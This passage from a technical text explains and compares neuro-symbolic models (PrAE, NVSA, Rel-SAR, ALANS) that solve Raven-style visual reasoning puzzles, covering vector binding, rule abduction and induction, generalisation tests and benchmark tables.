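|---|---|
| Red | +1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Blue | +1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Square | −1, +1, +1, +1 |
| Triangle | −1, −1, +1, −1 |
| Red × square | −1, −1, +1, +1 |
| Blue × triangle | −1, +1, −1, +1 |
| **Scene: red square and blue triangle** | −2, 0, 0, +2 |
| Blue × square | −1, −1, −1, −1 |
| Red × triangle | −1, +1, +1, −1 |
| **Scene: blue square and red triangle** | −2, 0, 0, −2 |

Adding the four attribute vectors without multiplying them first would give the same total for both scenes, whereas binding gives different totals. Multiplying a scene's vector by an object's vector, entry by entry, and adding up the results also shows whether the scene contains that object. For the first scene, this sum is 4 for the red square and the blue triangle, but 0 for the blue square and the red triangle.

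RAVEN's shapes can have five types, six sizes and ten colours, and they can appear in 22 places across the seven layouts. This makes 6,600 possible objects, each with its own product vector in a dictionary that stays fixed during training. A ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, learns to turn a panel into a vector of 512 numbers that resembles the sum of the vectors for the objects in it. NVSA then compares this vector with all 6,600 entries. To estimate whether the shape in a certain place is a triangle, it adds up the positive similarities for the 60 kinds of triangle that could be there. It does the same for the other types, then turns the totals into probabilities.

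NVSA then counts shapes much as PrAE does. For type, size and colour, it needs one value for the whole panel. It calculates the probability that all the shapes have each possible value and assigns the remainder to an extra "inconsistent" state. If a panel has two shapes and each is a triangle with probability 0.9 and a square with probability 0.1, the panel is "triangles" with probability 0.81, "squares" with 0.01 and "inconsistent" with 0.18. The extra state doesn't record which types are mixed, so a triangle with a circle gets the same panel-level description as a square with a pentagon.

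Hersche and colleagues compared the two frontends after training both on labels for every shape. They counted a panel as correct only if every attribute of every shape was right. NVSA's frontend described 99.8 percent of RAVEN's panels correctly and PrAE's 85.3 percent, even though they trained a separate copy of PrAE's frontend for each layout. On 3x3 grids, NVSA scored 98.6 percent and PrAE 74.0 percent. The vectors do not explain the whole gap. When they trained NVSA with the same kind of loss as PrAE, which uses one randomly chosen shape at a time, its score on 3x3 grids fell to 85.7 percent. The two frontends' networks also differ in design.

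The vectors can support simple reasoning even before the backend is used. In a separate test, Hersche and colleagues used analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to what?". Suppose A is a small square, B is a larger pentagon of the same colour in the same place, and C is a square identical to A but in another place. Any vector of +1s and −1s multiplied by itself gives all ones, so multiplying A by B cancels the colour and place they share and leaves "square to pentagon, size 2 to size 5". Multiplying that by C gives the larger pentagon in C's place. The method solved all 6,000 analogies that changed a single shape, but in these analogies C always had the same starting value as A for any attribute that changed. The method can only swap particular values and doesn't capture a general rule such as "three sizes larger", so applying "size 2 to size 5" to a shape of size 3 gives nothing meaningful.

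Binding also occurs in models that don't separate perception from symbolic reasoning. *Efficient Vector Symbolic Architectures from Histogram Recovery* points out that attention in transformers essentially binds and adds vectors in the same way.

### New combinations of familiar attributes

A backend that reasons systematically is of little use if the frontend fails on unfamiliar shapes. Hersche and colleagues tested this with a single shape in a 2x2 grid. In one version, the training panels contained every type of shape in the first quadrant, but only triangles in the other three. The test panels contained the other types in those three quadrants. The training panels therefore included squares, and triangles in the lower right, but no squares in the lower right.

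NVSA scored zero here and on every other pair of attributes tested. It fails because of the multiplication that solves the binding problem. The vector for "red × square" is no more similar to "red × triangle" than to any other entry in the dictionary, so learning to recognise one doesn't help with the other. Training makes this worse by raising the score of the correct entry and lowering all the others, so the score of a combination missing from the training panels is only ever pushed down. The product vector does have parts, since anyone who knows the vector for "red" can divide it out, but the network has to learn each product separately, like the person with the phrase book in Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument.

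Hersche and colleagues then tried a mixed code. It multiplies each value by a vector for its attribute and adds the results:

object = (TYPE × square) + (SIZE × 3) + (COLOUR × grey) + (POSITION × lower right)

Two objects that differ only in colour now share three of the four terms. The researchers also changed the vectors for colour and size, giving the smallest and largest values opposite vectors and training the network to space the others evenly between them.

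Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with their own model, Rel-SAR, in *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture*. Rel-SAR also adds up an object's attributes, but multiplies the whole object by a vector for its position. They ran it once with random vectors for the values and once with graded vectors, which are similar for neighbouring values. The table gives the percentage of test panels that each frontend described correctly.

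| Attributes in new combinations | NVSA, product code | NVSA, mixed code | Rel-SAR, random vectors | Rel-SAR, graded vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and type | 0 | 0 | 0 | 26.8 |
| Position and size | 0 | 15.1 | 0 | 31.4 |
| Position and colour | 0 | 34.8 | 0 | 73.5 |
| Type and size | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13.9 |
| Type and colour | 0 | 72.0 | 0 | 89.5 |
| Size and colour | 0 | 29.3 | 0 | 82.6 |

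With random vectors, Rel-SAR scored zero even on type, size and colour, whose terms it adds instead of multiplying. Separate terms for each attribute are therefore not enough. NVSA's improvement with the mixed code probably comes more from the graded vectors for colour and size than from the addition, although the two models use different networks and training losses.

Rel-SAR did far better on the three pairs that include colour than on the other three, possibly because of how Hersche and colleagues divided the values. Of the ten colours, numbered 0 to 9, the training data paired 0, 3, 6 and 8 with every type of shape, so each remaining colour is one step from one of these. A network trained on squares in colours 3 and 6 can approximate a square in colour 4 by interpolating. Types have no such order, and Sun and colleagues attribute the low score for type and size to the lack of a gradual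 transition from, say, a triangle to a square. The graded vectors therefore seem to help the frontend fill gaps along a scale more than they help it recombine parts. In PGM's terms, this is closer to the interpolation regime than to held-out triples.

Sun and colleagues used graded vectors only for this test. Rel-SAR's standard frontend uses random vectors, which they chose to help the network encode panels, and a later step converts the frontend's output into vectors suitable for arithmetic. So the version that solves whole puzzles is the one that scored zero. RAVEN's ordinary test puzzles do not expose this weakness, probably because the 42,000 training puzzles, with sixteen panels each, include nearly all of the 6,600 possible objects.

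PrAE should handle familiar shapes in new places, because it applies the same network to every region. It is less clear whether its branches for type, size and colour would handle new combinations, since they learn from the same training images and nothing forces the type branch to ignore colour. Neither group included PrAE in this comparison.

### More shapes than in training

Vector codes generalised better when the new element was the number of shapes. Hersche and colleagues trained NVSA's frontend on every possible panel with one shape, then tested it on panels with more. In the 2x2 grid, it correctly described 92.4 percent of panels with two shapes, 68.1 percent with three and 19.3 percent with four. When they added panels with two shapes to the training set, accuracy rose to 97.3 percent for both three and four shapes. Vector addition works here because a panel with four shapes is represented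 as a sum of object vectors already used in training, only with more terms.

The 3x3 grid is harder because it can hold up to nine shapes. The next table shows the percentage of five-shape and nine-shape panels that each frontend described correctly, by the largest number of shapes in any panel of its training set.

| Most shapes in a training panel | NVSA, five shapes | NVSA, nine shapes | Rel-SAR, five shapes | Rel-SAR, nine shapes |
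|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30.7 | 0 | 70.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 82.4 | 17.3 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 91.8 | 67.8 | 100 | 100 |

NVSA's frontend detects a shape when the similarity exceeds a threshold, and it tended to miss shapes in full panels. Hersche and colleagues therefore favoured lower thresholds. This gave NVSA a little help, because the choice drew on knowledge of how the test panels differ from the training panels.

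Rel-SAR made no errors after training on panels with up to three shapes. After training on single shapes, it got only 0.2 percent of two-shape panels right, compared with 77.6 percent for NVSA. It failed in the same way on the 2x2 grid, where Sun and colleagues found that the probabilities it assigned to each place always added up to about one shape, whatever the panel contained. The network had learned from its training data that every panel contains exactly one shape.

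## Choosing rules from a given list

PrAE's backend works from the frontend's probabilities and has no weights to train. Zhang and colleagues gave it a list of rules based on those Carpenter and colleagues had found in Raven's problems, and wrote each rule as a condition on the values in a row. For the sum rule on number, the third panel must hold as many shapes as the first two together. The backend uses this condition both to test whether the rule fits the visible panels and to predict the missing one.

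### Scoring every rule

Abduction gives each rule on the list a probability. For a rule *r* on one attribute,

P(*r*) ∝ Σ P(*s*₁ = *S*₁) × … × P(*s*₈ = *S*₈).

Here *s*₁ to *s*₈ are the attribute's values in the eight visible panels, and *S*₁ to *S*₈ are one possible reading of them. The product is the probability the frontend assigns to that reading, and the sum runs over all readings that obey the rule. The symbol ∝ means that the backend rescales the scores of all the listed rules to add up to one. The backend repeats the calculation for every attribute.

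Suppose the top row of a 3x3 grid puzzle contains 1, 2 and 3 shapes. The frontend gives the first panel a probability of 0.9 for one shape and 0.1 for two, the second 0.8 for two and 0.2 for three, and the third 0.9 for three and 0.1 for four. The row then has eight possible readings, four of which fit the rule "first plus second", the rule "add one", or both.

| Reading | Probability | First plus second | Add one |
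|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.648 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.018 | 0.018 | – |
| 2, 2, 4 | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.008 | 0.008 | – |
| 2, 3, 4 | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 | – | 0.002 |
| **Total** | | **0.674** | **0.650** |

The two rules score almost the same because both fit the most likely reading. The sum rule scores slightly higher only because of readings that are probably wrong, so the second row is needed to choose between them.

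If that row contains 1, 3 and 4 shapes, the frontend might assign a probability of 0.1 to two shapes in the first panel, 0.2 to two in the second and 0.1 to three in the third, with the rest on the correct counts. The sum rule then scores 0.684 and "add one" only 0.090. The bottom row begins with 1 and 2, and the frontend gives these panels the same probabilities as the first two panels of the top row. Every possible pair has a sum that fits in the grid, so the sum rule gets a factor of 1. "Add one" gets 0.74, the probability that the second panel has exactly one more shape than the first. Multiplying the scores for the three rows gives 0.461 for the sum rule and 0.043 for "add one". If the list contained only these two rules, the sum rule would have a probability of 91 percent.

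### Predicting the panel and picking a candidate

At test time, PrAE selects the most probable rule for each attribute and executes it on the bottom row. For a rule that combines two panels, the probability that the missing panel has the value *k* is

P(*s*₉ = *k*) ∝ Σ P(*s*₇ = *i*) × P(*s*₈ = *j*),

where the sum runs over every pair *i*, *j* that gives *k* under the rule. In the example, four shapes can come from 1 + 3 or 2 + 2, which gives 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. Three shapes get 0.72 and five get 0.02. The prediction thus carries over the frontend's doubts about the bottom row.

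PrAE then compares this prediction with the frontend's description of each candidate. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far two probability distributions lie from their average. With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no values in common. A candidate that the frontend describes as three shapes (0.9) or four (0.1) has a divergence of 0.04 from the prediction. One described as four shapes (0.9) or five (0.1) has a divergence of 0.52. The total distance of a candidate *c* from the predicted description *ŝ* is

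*d*(*ŝ*, *c*) = Σ JSD( P(*ŝ*ᵃ), P(*c*ᵃ) ),

summed over the attributes *a*, and PrAE picks the candidate with the smallest total. The candidates play no part in the prediction itself, so the answer-set shortcut cannot help here. Zhang and colleagues also fed predicted values into RAVEN's drawing program to produce an image of the answer. One of their drawings differed from the official answer only in the rotation of its shapes, which no rule governs.

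### What "without attribute annotations" means

To train the frontend on whole puzzles, PrAE converts the distances into probabilities for the eight candidates, P(*c*) ∝ exp(−*d*), and training raises the probability of the correct one. During training, the backend draws a rule at random according to the abduced probabilities, but the gradients that normally train a network cannot pass through a random draw. Zhang and colleagues therefore use REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that makes a choice more or less likely according to how well it turned out.

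The answers alone did not work well. Early in training, the frontend's outputs mean nothing, so neither do the rules drawn from them. The researchers therefore added a second term to the training loss, which penalises the model when it gives the correct rule a low probability:

*L* = E[*L*(answer)] + Σ λₐ *L*(ruleₐ).

E stands for the average over the random draws, and λₐ sets the weight of the rule label for attribute *a*. Training proceeds in three stages:

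1. The frontend learns only to detect whether a region contains a shape.
2. It keeps that part fixed and learns type, size and colour.
3. All parts train together with REINFORCE.

Zhang and colleagues say that PrAE learns without visual attribute annotations. No label identifies a particular shape as a large grey square, but the rule labels indirectly carry much of the same information. If a puzzle is labelled as having a progression in size and a constant colour, the size branch must output values that progress and the colour branch must output values that stay the same. Over thousands of puzzles, this pushes each branch towards the property it is named after. The designers also supply the names of the attributes, the number of values each can take and the meaning of every rule.

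PrAE drew part of its motivation from research on people in the Amazon who could solve such puzzles without schooling in the attributes. Those people had no rule labels either, so PrAE only partly matches their situation.

### Transfer from one layout to the others

To test generalisation, Zhang and colleagues trained PrAE and nine other models only on 2x2 grids, then tested them on all seven layouts. The table gives accuracy in percent for PrAE and for CoPINet, the best of the others on RAVEN. The human scores are for RAVEN.

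| Test layout | PrAE, RAVEN | PrAE, I-RAVEN | CoPINet, RAVEN | CoPINet, I-RAVEN | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x2 grid (used in training) | 78.6 | 85.4 | 61.6 | 31.1 | 81.8 |
| Single central shape | 76.5 | 90.5 | 49.5 | 24.5 | 95.5 |
| Left and right | 90.1 | 96.3 | 68.1 | 20.6 | 86.4 |
| Top and bottom | 90.9 | 97.4 | 65.4 | 19.9 | 81.8 |
| Shape inside a shape | 48.1 | 63.5 | 39.6 | 19.0 | 86.4 |
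| Grid inside a shape | 42.6 | 60.7 | 34.6 | 19.5 | 81.8 |
| 3x3 grid | 28.6 | 45.6 | 52.2 | 25.4 | 79.6 |
| **Average** | **65.0** | **77.0** | **53.0** | **22.8** | **84.4** |

The comparison is clearer on I-RAVEN, where the best single network, SRAN, averaged 29.1 percent, while PrAE solved almost every puzzle in the two layouts with one shape in each half. CoPINet did much better on RAVEN than on I-RAVEN even in layouts it had never seen, which suggests that the answer-set shortcut transfers between layouts more easily than the rules do. The shortcut probably also explains why CoPINet beat PrAE on RAVEN's 3x3 grids, since PrAE was well ahead when the same matrices came with I-RAVEN's candidate answers.

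PrAE scored 12 points higher on I-RAVEN than on RAVEN. In I-RAVEN, four of the seven wrong candidates differ from the answer in two or three attributes instead of one, so PrAE is less likely to choose a wrong candidate when its prediction is wrong or vague about one attribute.

The backend is the same in every layout, so the test mainly measures whether the frontend can read new scenes. The frontend performed poorly when one shape enclosed others, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the unfamiliar look of the overlapping regions.

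The number of shapes makes 3x3 grids difficult. The frontend's uncertainty about individual shapes accumulates within each panel, and abduction then multiplies the probabilities for eight panels. If the frontend assigns a probability of 0.95 to the true size of every shape, the correct reading of the matrix has the following probabilities.

| Shapes in each panel | One panel | All eight panels |
|---|---|---|
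| 1 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 0.02 |

A small value does no harm if every other rule scores even lower, but it makes the model more likely to choose a wrong rule when misreadings happen to fit it. PrAE showed this effect. Its frontend identified sizes about equally well in RAVEN's 2x2 and 3x3 grids, but it chose the right rule for size 90 percent of the time in the 2x2 grids and 65 percent of the time in the 3x3 grids.

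### Replacing the search with vector arithmetic

The 3x3 grid also makes abduction so slow that Zhang and colleagues could not train PrAE on it. Each of the grid's nine places can be full or empty, which gives 511 arrangements, not counting the empty panel. Under distribute three, a solver has to consider every choice of three arrangements and, for each choice, the twelve ways to lay them out so that none repeats in a row or column, which comes to about 265 million cases. PrAE avoids most of this work by searching only some of the cases, but it loses some accuracy.

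Hersche and colleagues designed NVSA's backend to cover all the cases without listing them. It represents each number by a vector divided into blocks, each containing a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. Binding two vectors adds the positions of their ones block by block, and a position that runs past the end of a block wraps around to the start. The vector for 2 is the vector for 1 bound with itself, the vector for 3 binds in another copy, and so on. This scheme is called fractional power encoding. NVSA uses four blocks of 256 places, but the next table uses four blocks of ten places, numbered 0 to 9.

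| Number | Positions of the ones |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 7, 1, 9 |
| 2 | 6, 4, 2, 8 |
| 3 | 9, 1, 3, 7 |
| 4 | 2, 8, 4, 6 |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

Binding the vectors for 1 and 2 gives the positions 3 + 6 = 9, 7 + 4 = 11 (which becomes 1), 1 + 2 = 3 and 9 + 8 = 17 (which becomes 7). These are the positions for 3, so binding has added the numbers.

An uncertain panel becomes a weighted sum of such vectors. Writing **1** for the vector of the number 1, the first two panels of the earlier top row are 0.9 **1** + 0.1 **2** and 0.8 **2** + 0.2 **3**. Binding them multiplies out all the combinations in one operation:

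0.72 **3** + 0.26 **4** + 0.02 **5**.

NVSA then measures the similarity between this vector and the third panel's vector, 0.9 **3** + 0.1 **4**. Only matching numbers contribute, so the result is 0.72 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.674, the same value PrAE found by going through the readings. In practice, the vectors of different numbers may overlap slightly by chance, so NVSA treats similarities below 0.05 as zero.

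For the distribute-three rule, NVSA assigns an unrelated random vector to each value and binds the vectors for the three panels of a row. If it used powers here, a row with 1, 2 and 6 shapes would give the same product as one with 2, 3 and 4, since both add up to 9. The order of binding makes no difference, so two rows with the same values in any order give the same product. To predict the missing panel, NVSA takes the product of a complete row and unbinds the two known panels of the bottom row, which leaves the third value. It still works directly with the probabilities for progression and arithmetic on position, where RAVEN's rules do not amount to ordinary addition.

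Hersche and colleagues timed the backends on 2,000 RAVEN puzzles per layout, using correct scene descriptions and ordinary processors. They also built a version of PrAE that searches every case.

| Backend | 2x2 grid: accuracy (%) | 2x2 grid: minutes | 3x3 grid: accuracy (%) | 3x3 grid: minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE, restricted search | 94.7 | 1.0 | 94.2 | 648.1 |
| PrAE, full search | 98.8 | 1.1 | 97.5 | 15,408.5 |
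| NVSA | 99.2 | 12.6 | 96.9 | 63.2 |

On 3x3 grids, NVSA took about two seconds per puzzle, compared with nearly eight minutes for the full search, which is the source of the claim that NVSA is 244 times faster. It also needed less than 10 gigabytes of memory instead of more than 53. NVSA was only about ten times faster than PrAE as published, and on 2x2 grids it was more than ten times slower, because handling the vectors takes longer than handling the few cases they replace. The benefit of NVSA is that it makes training on large grids feasible.

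### How accurate the complete systems are

Because NVSA needs less computation, Hersche and colleagues could train a separate model for each layout, using answers and rule labels as PrAE does. They retrained PrAE and the single network SCL for comparison. The table also includes the published scores for SCL and the results Sun and colleagues report for two later models, the split design Rel-SAR and the single network DRNet. "Shape labels" means that training also used the true attributes of every shape.

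| Model | RAVEN | I-RAVEN | RAVEN, 3x3 grid | I-RAVEN, 3x3 grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrAE, retrained | 60.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 | 47.4 |
| SCL, retrained | 87.2 | 84.3 | 63.5 | 43.0 |
| SCL, published | 91.6 | 95.0 | 82.5 | 89.5 |
| NVSA | 87.7 | 88.1 | 57.1 | 54.3 |
| NVSA with shape labels | 98.5 | 99.0 | 96.3 | 97.1 |
| Rel-SAR | 96.5 | 98.0 | 96.2 | 98.1 |
| Rel-SAR with shape labels | 96.6 | 98.1 | 96.6 | 97.8 |
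| DRNet | 96.9 | 97.6 | – | – |

NVSA scored only half a point higher than the retrained SCL on RAVEN and about four points higher on I-RAVEN, and it was behind SCL's published scores on both. Hersche and colleagues trained a separate SCL for each layout, so each copy trained on only a seventh of the puzzles, which may explain why SCL scored lower than in its published results. NVSA's 27-point lead over PrAE on RAVEN is also hard to interpret, because PrAE may again have trained only on 2x2 grids. Its scores across layouts follow much the same pattern as in the transfer test.

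On familiar kinds of puzzle, a complete list of correct rules gave NVSA little or no advantage over a network that had to learn everything. NVSA's weak point was perception. Its backend solved 96.9 percent of 3x3 grid puzzles when given correct descriptions, and it did just as well with a frontend trained using shape labels. With a frontend trained using only answers and rule labels, the score fell to 57.1 percent.

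PGM was harder still, and Hersche and colleagues needed four image networks instead of one, because one network usually learned only one attribute and left the others at chance. They trained these networks on puzzles with just one rule and added a small network to detect which attributes had rules. NVSA scored 68.3 percent in the neutral regime, a few points above WReN. MRNet also scored 68.3 percent when they retrained it, but 93.4 percent in its original paper. Hersche and colleagues did not report results for PGM's other regimes, where single networks fail and a list of rules should be most useful.

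### Familiar rules on unfamiliar attributes

A separate test on I-RAVEN more closely resembles PGM's held-out triples. Hersche and colleagues removed every training puzzle that combined a particular rule with a particular attribute, such as progression on colour, and then tested NVSA only on puzzles with that combination. They used the layout with a left and a right part, where NVSA normally solves nearly every puzzle.

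| Rule left out | Type | Size | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100 | 100 | 99.9 |
| Progression | 81.8 | 100 | 81.7 |
| Distribute three | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Arithmetic | – | 77.8 | 80.9 |

CoPINet scored between 25 and 39 percent on the combinations it was tested on, and LEN, another single network, scored between 22 and 30 percent. These figures come from the paper that introduced SCL, but the comparison does not include SCL.

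NVSA's backend already has all the rules and can apply them to any attribute, so removing puzzles from training affects only the frontend. This also explains why NVSA lost accuracy on progression and arithmetic. Both depend on the order and spacing of values, which the frontend learns from training puzzles with those rules. For constant and distribute three, the frontend only has to tell values apart. Hersche and colleagues suggest a similar explanation.

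### One equation instead of a list

Rel-SAR needs fewer separate rules than PrAE or NVSA. Sun and colleagues noticed that most of RAVEN's rules are versions of a single equation,

*a* × *v*₁ + *b* × *v*₂ + *c* × *v*₃ = *r*,

where *v*₁ to *v*₃ are the values in a row. Each rule corresponds to a particular choice of coefficients.

| Rule | *a* | *b* | *c* | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
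| Progression | 0 | −1 | +1 | The step: ±1 or ±2 |
| Arithmetic, sum | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Arithmetic, difference | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Distribute three | +1 | +1 | +1 | Any total that is the same in every row |

A small network generates candidate coefficients from the visible panels. Rel-SAR computes *r* for each row, or for each pair of neighbouring panels when *a* is 0, and checks how well the results agree. It then solves the equation for the missing value. All these steps use vectors, with powers and binding in place of multiplication and addition.

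Rel-SAR needs two extra devices for position. In progression, all the shapes move along by one place. Rel-SAR uses vectors that repeat after the last place, so a shape that leaves one end of the grid reappears at the other. In arithmetic, the third panel contains the places filled in either of the first two panels, or those filled in one but not the other. Rel-SAR handles this with a second equation built from logical operations.

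The shared equation makes Rel-SAR's test for distribute three too loose. A row with 1, 2 and 6 shapes and a row with 2, 3 and 4 shapes have the same total, so they pass the test even though they break the rule. This apparently matters little in RAVEN, where the other rules rarely produce such rows.

Rel-SAR matched DRNet when trained without shape labels, and adding the labels barely helped. Sun and colleagues credit its lead over NVSA to how it represents position and rules, but their evidence for a better backend is weak. Their table of results with correct scene descriptions lists Rel-SAR at 99.2 percent and NVSA at 88.1, but the second figure is NVSA's score from pixels. With correct descriptions, NVSA's backend solved 96.9 percent of RAVEN's 3x3 grids, and Rel-SAR's solved 97.7 percent of I-RAVEN's. Most of the improvement on whole puzzles therefore probably comes from a better-trained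 frontend. Rel-SAR uses a larger image network and longer vectors, and its rule labels supply exact target coefficients, which may be a more informative training signal than NVSA's randomly drawn rules.

Letting a network propose the rules also weakened generalisation. When Sun and colleagues left combinations of rule and attribute out of training, using a single central shape and correct descriptions, Rel-SAR scored at least 97.9 percent on every combination involving type or size. On colour, it scored 96.8 percent with constant left out, 89.5 with progression, 86.4 with arithmetic and 70.7 with distribute three. NVSA scored 100 percent on that last combination from pixels, though in another layout. Sun and colleagues point out that colour has ten values while type has five and size six, so the network had to apply rules to larger numbers than it had been trained to use with them. A rule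 in a program works for any number, but a network that learned when to use the rule may fail to identify it when the numbers are larger. This isn't inevitable, since Learn-VRF and ARLC, two earlier systems that learn rules over vectors, scored at least 98.8 percent on every colour rule in the same comparison.

### What the rule list contributes

The backends of PrAE and NVSA have all four of RAVEN's rule families built in, so no RAVEN puzzle uses a rule these models lack. One can object that the people who wrote the rules did the generalising, not the model. Zhang and colleagues partly concede this. They list PrAE's need for strong prior knowledge of the rules among its limitations and say that an ideal method would induce the rules itself.

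PrAE can assign a high probability to the wrong rule when the right one is not on its list. Suppose the two complete rows have 2, 3, 6 and 1, 4, 4 shapes, so that the third number is the product of the first two, and the bottom row begins 2, 4. The answer is eight. No rule on PrAE's list fits, but if the frontend gives some probability to five shapes in the third panel of each complete row, the sum rule gets a small score. Abduction rescales the scores to add up to one, so this small score can become a high probability, and PrAE would then predict six. A person reading the output would see a clear rule and a confident choice. The scores before rescaling would be a better warning because they would all be low.

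Yang and Kunda classify neuro-symbolic solvers as a special case of matching predefined rules, but they reject the conclusion that such solvers cannot generalise. They compare the rules to those of arithmetic, a few of which cover all the integers because the symbols are not tied to particular things. How widely a fixed set of rules applies depends on the scene descriptions it is given. If these can express everything relevant about a new scene, the existing rules apply to it immediately.

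The transfer test supports this reply, since PrAE far outscored the single networks on I-RAVEN in layouts missing from its training. In the opposite case, Li's transformer received perfect descriptions but did badly on rules missing from its training. Applying known rules to new scenes is also the ability Fodor and Pylyshyn had in mind, because their speaker already knows the words and the grammar. This ability is useful wherever people know the rules and lack only a way to read the scene. But the transfer test cannot show that separating perception from reasoning produced the gain, because the single networks had no list of rules.

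There is also no sharp line between choosing a rule and constructing one. Yang and Kunda observe that a model given a few specific rules is matching, one given the building blocks of a huge space of rules is inducing, and many designs fall in between. Rel-SAR is an in-between design, since its equation could express rules that RAVEN never uses, such as "twice the first minus the second". Sun and colleagues trained its backend on correct descriptions without rule labels, requiring only that the rows, with the correct answer filled in, agree on *r*. The backend still solved 99.2 percent of I-RAVEN. When they trained the model from pixels, they found that it struggled to learn meaningful descriptions without rule labels, so the labels were needed more for learning perception than for learning reasoning.

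## Inducing rules that were not written in

PrAE and NVSA can only choose from rules that people wrote in advance. ALANS (ALgebra-Aware Neuro-Semi-Symbolic learner) keeps PrAE's frontend but finds each puzzle's rule by solving an equation, without predefined rules such as "add one" or "first plus second". In *Few-shot Concept Induction through Lenses of Intelligence Quotient Tests*, Zhang (2022) concedes that PrAE turns induction into abduction because it uses explicit knowledge of the rules, and presents ALANS as a full implementation of induction. Whether that description is accurate depends on what the equation already assumes.

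### Values as powers of a matrix

ALANS first turns every attribute value into a matrix, a square table of numbers. The idea comes from Giuseppe Peano's axioms, which build the whole numbers out of zero and a successor function that leads from each number to the next. For each attribute, ALANS learns one matrix *Z* to stand for zero (its entries need not be 0) and another, *S*, to stand for the successor. The code for the value *k* is

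*V*(*k*) = *S*ᵏ *Z*,

so the code for 3 is *S* × *S* × *S* × *Z*.

In a toy version, *S* has the top row 1, 1 and the bottom row 0, 1, and *Z* is the identity matrix, which leaves any matrix it multiplies unchanged. *V*(*k*) then has the top row 1, *k* and the bottom row 0, 1. Multiplying *V*(1) by *V*(2) gives *V*(3), because multiplying powers of *S* adds their exponents. The matrices that ALANS learns will be less tidy, but they follow the same pattern.

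### Solving for the rule

The rule is a matrix too. For a rule with two inputs, such as a sum, ALANS looks for the matrix *T* that comes closest to satisfying *V*₁ *T* *V*₂ = *V*₃ in both complete rows, where *V*₁ to *V*₃ are the codes of the three panels in a row. Zhang and colleagues write this as minimising

ℓ(*T*) = Σ E[ ‖*V*₁ *T* *V*₂ − *V*₃‖² ] + λ ‖*T*‖².

The double bars with the small 2 mean the sum of the squared entries, and Σ adds up the two rows. E is the average over all possible readings of the panels, weighted by the frontend's probabilities, and λ sets a penalty on large entries in *T*. This is regularised linear regression, so ALANS can compute the best *T* with a formula instead of searching for it.

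In the toy code, one row determines *T*, and the other row can be used to check it. For a row with *a*, *b* and *c* shapes, *T* must equal *S* to the power *c* − *a* − *b* to satisfy the equation. The table ignores the penalty and assumes perfect perception.

| Complete rows | *T* required by the first | *T* required by the second | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 4 | *S*⁰ | *S*⁰ | The sum rule |
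| 1, 2, 4 and 1, 3, 5 | *S*¹ | *S*¹ | "The sum plus one" |
| 2, 3, 6 and 1, 4, 4 | *S*¹ | *S*⁻¹ | No matrix fits both rows |
| 2, 2, 2 and 3, 3, 3 | *S*⁻² | *S*⁻³ | No matrix fits both rows |

The first line is the puzzle worked by hand earlier. Its bottom row begins 1, 2, and *V*(1) *S*⁰ *V*(2) gives *V*(3), the right answer. RAVEN never uses the rule in the second line, and PrAE does not have it built in, but the same calculation finds it. The third line is the multiplication puzzle that would mislead PrAE. This code would also fail on it, because multiplying powers can only express rules that add.

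The last line is a constant rule, which needs a different form of equation. For rules with one input, ALANS treats the second input as fixed and absorbs it into *T*, so *T* must turn one panel's code into the next panel's. For distribute three, it treats each row as a single item made of three values. ALANS fits all three forms and gives each a probability proportional to exp(−ℓ). In the first puzzle, the best one-input rule in the toy code leaves an error of ℓ = 0.67, because the steps between neighbouring panels are 1, 1, 2 and 1, while the sum leaves no error. If these were the only two forms, the sum would get 66 percent probability.

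To execute the rule, ALANS finds the matrix closest to *V*₇ *T* *V*₈, where *V*₇ and *V*₈ are the codes of the two panels in the bottom row. It then gives each value *k* a probability that falls with the distance between that matrix and *V*(*k*). In the toy code, even a perfect prediction of three shapes gives 3 a probability of only 56 percent, with 21 percent each for 2 and 4, because neighbouring codes lie close together. Training can sharpen these probabilities by adjusting *S* and *Z* to space the codes further apart. ALANS then picks a candidate as PrAE does.

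ALANS solves for a new *T* in every puzzle, while training adjusts only the frontend and the matrices *S* and *Z*. The solution changes smoothly with the frontend's probabilities, so errors can pass back through it without the random draws that PrAE needs. But averaging over readings lets the less likely ones distort *T*, even when the most likely reading is correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the frontend has to be certain as well as right. They suggest that drawing single readings at random could avoid the problem but would make training harder.

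### What the designers still supply

Sun and colleagues describe ALANS as eliminating the need for manual rule definitions. This is true of individual rules, but the designers still define the three forms a rule can take. ALANS chooses among these forms by how well they fit, which is abduction. It uses induction only to work out the matrix within the chosen form.

The code for the values also builds in the knowledge that an attribute's values are ordered and that a step means the same everywhere in that order. This is natural for number and size, and it works for type because RAVEN numbers its shapes from triangle to circle. Since multiplying powers adds their exponents, a model that has learned *S* from progressions has almost nothing more to learn for sums, provided that someone has supplied the two-input form. The powers could also represent an eleventh colour, although the frontend could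 not output one.

ALANS also treats the attributes as independent. It solves a separate equation for each attribute and multiplies the resulting probabilities for each candidate answer, so it cannot express a rule such as "the larger the shapes, the fewer of them". Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say it could cause failures when attributes are correlated.

Finally, like PrAE, the model is trained with rule labels and a three-stage schedule, although the labels only have to specify the form of each rule. Zhang and colleagues call the schedule crucial. They warn on their code page that training from scratch is "extremely hard" and provide partly trained models to start from. The code supports training only on layouts with a single part.

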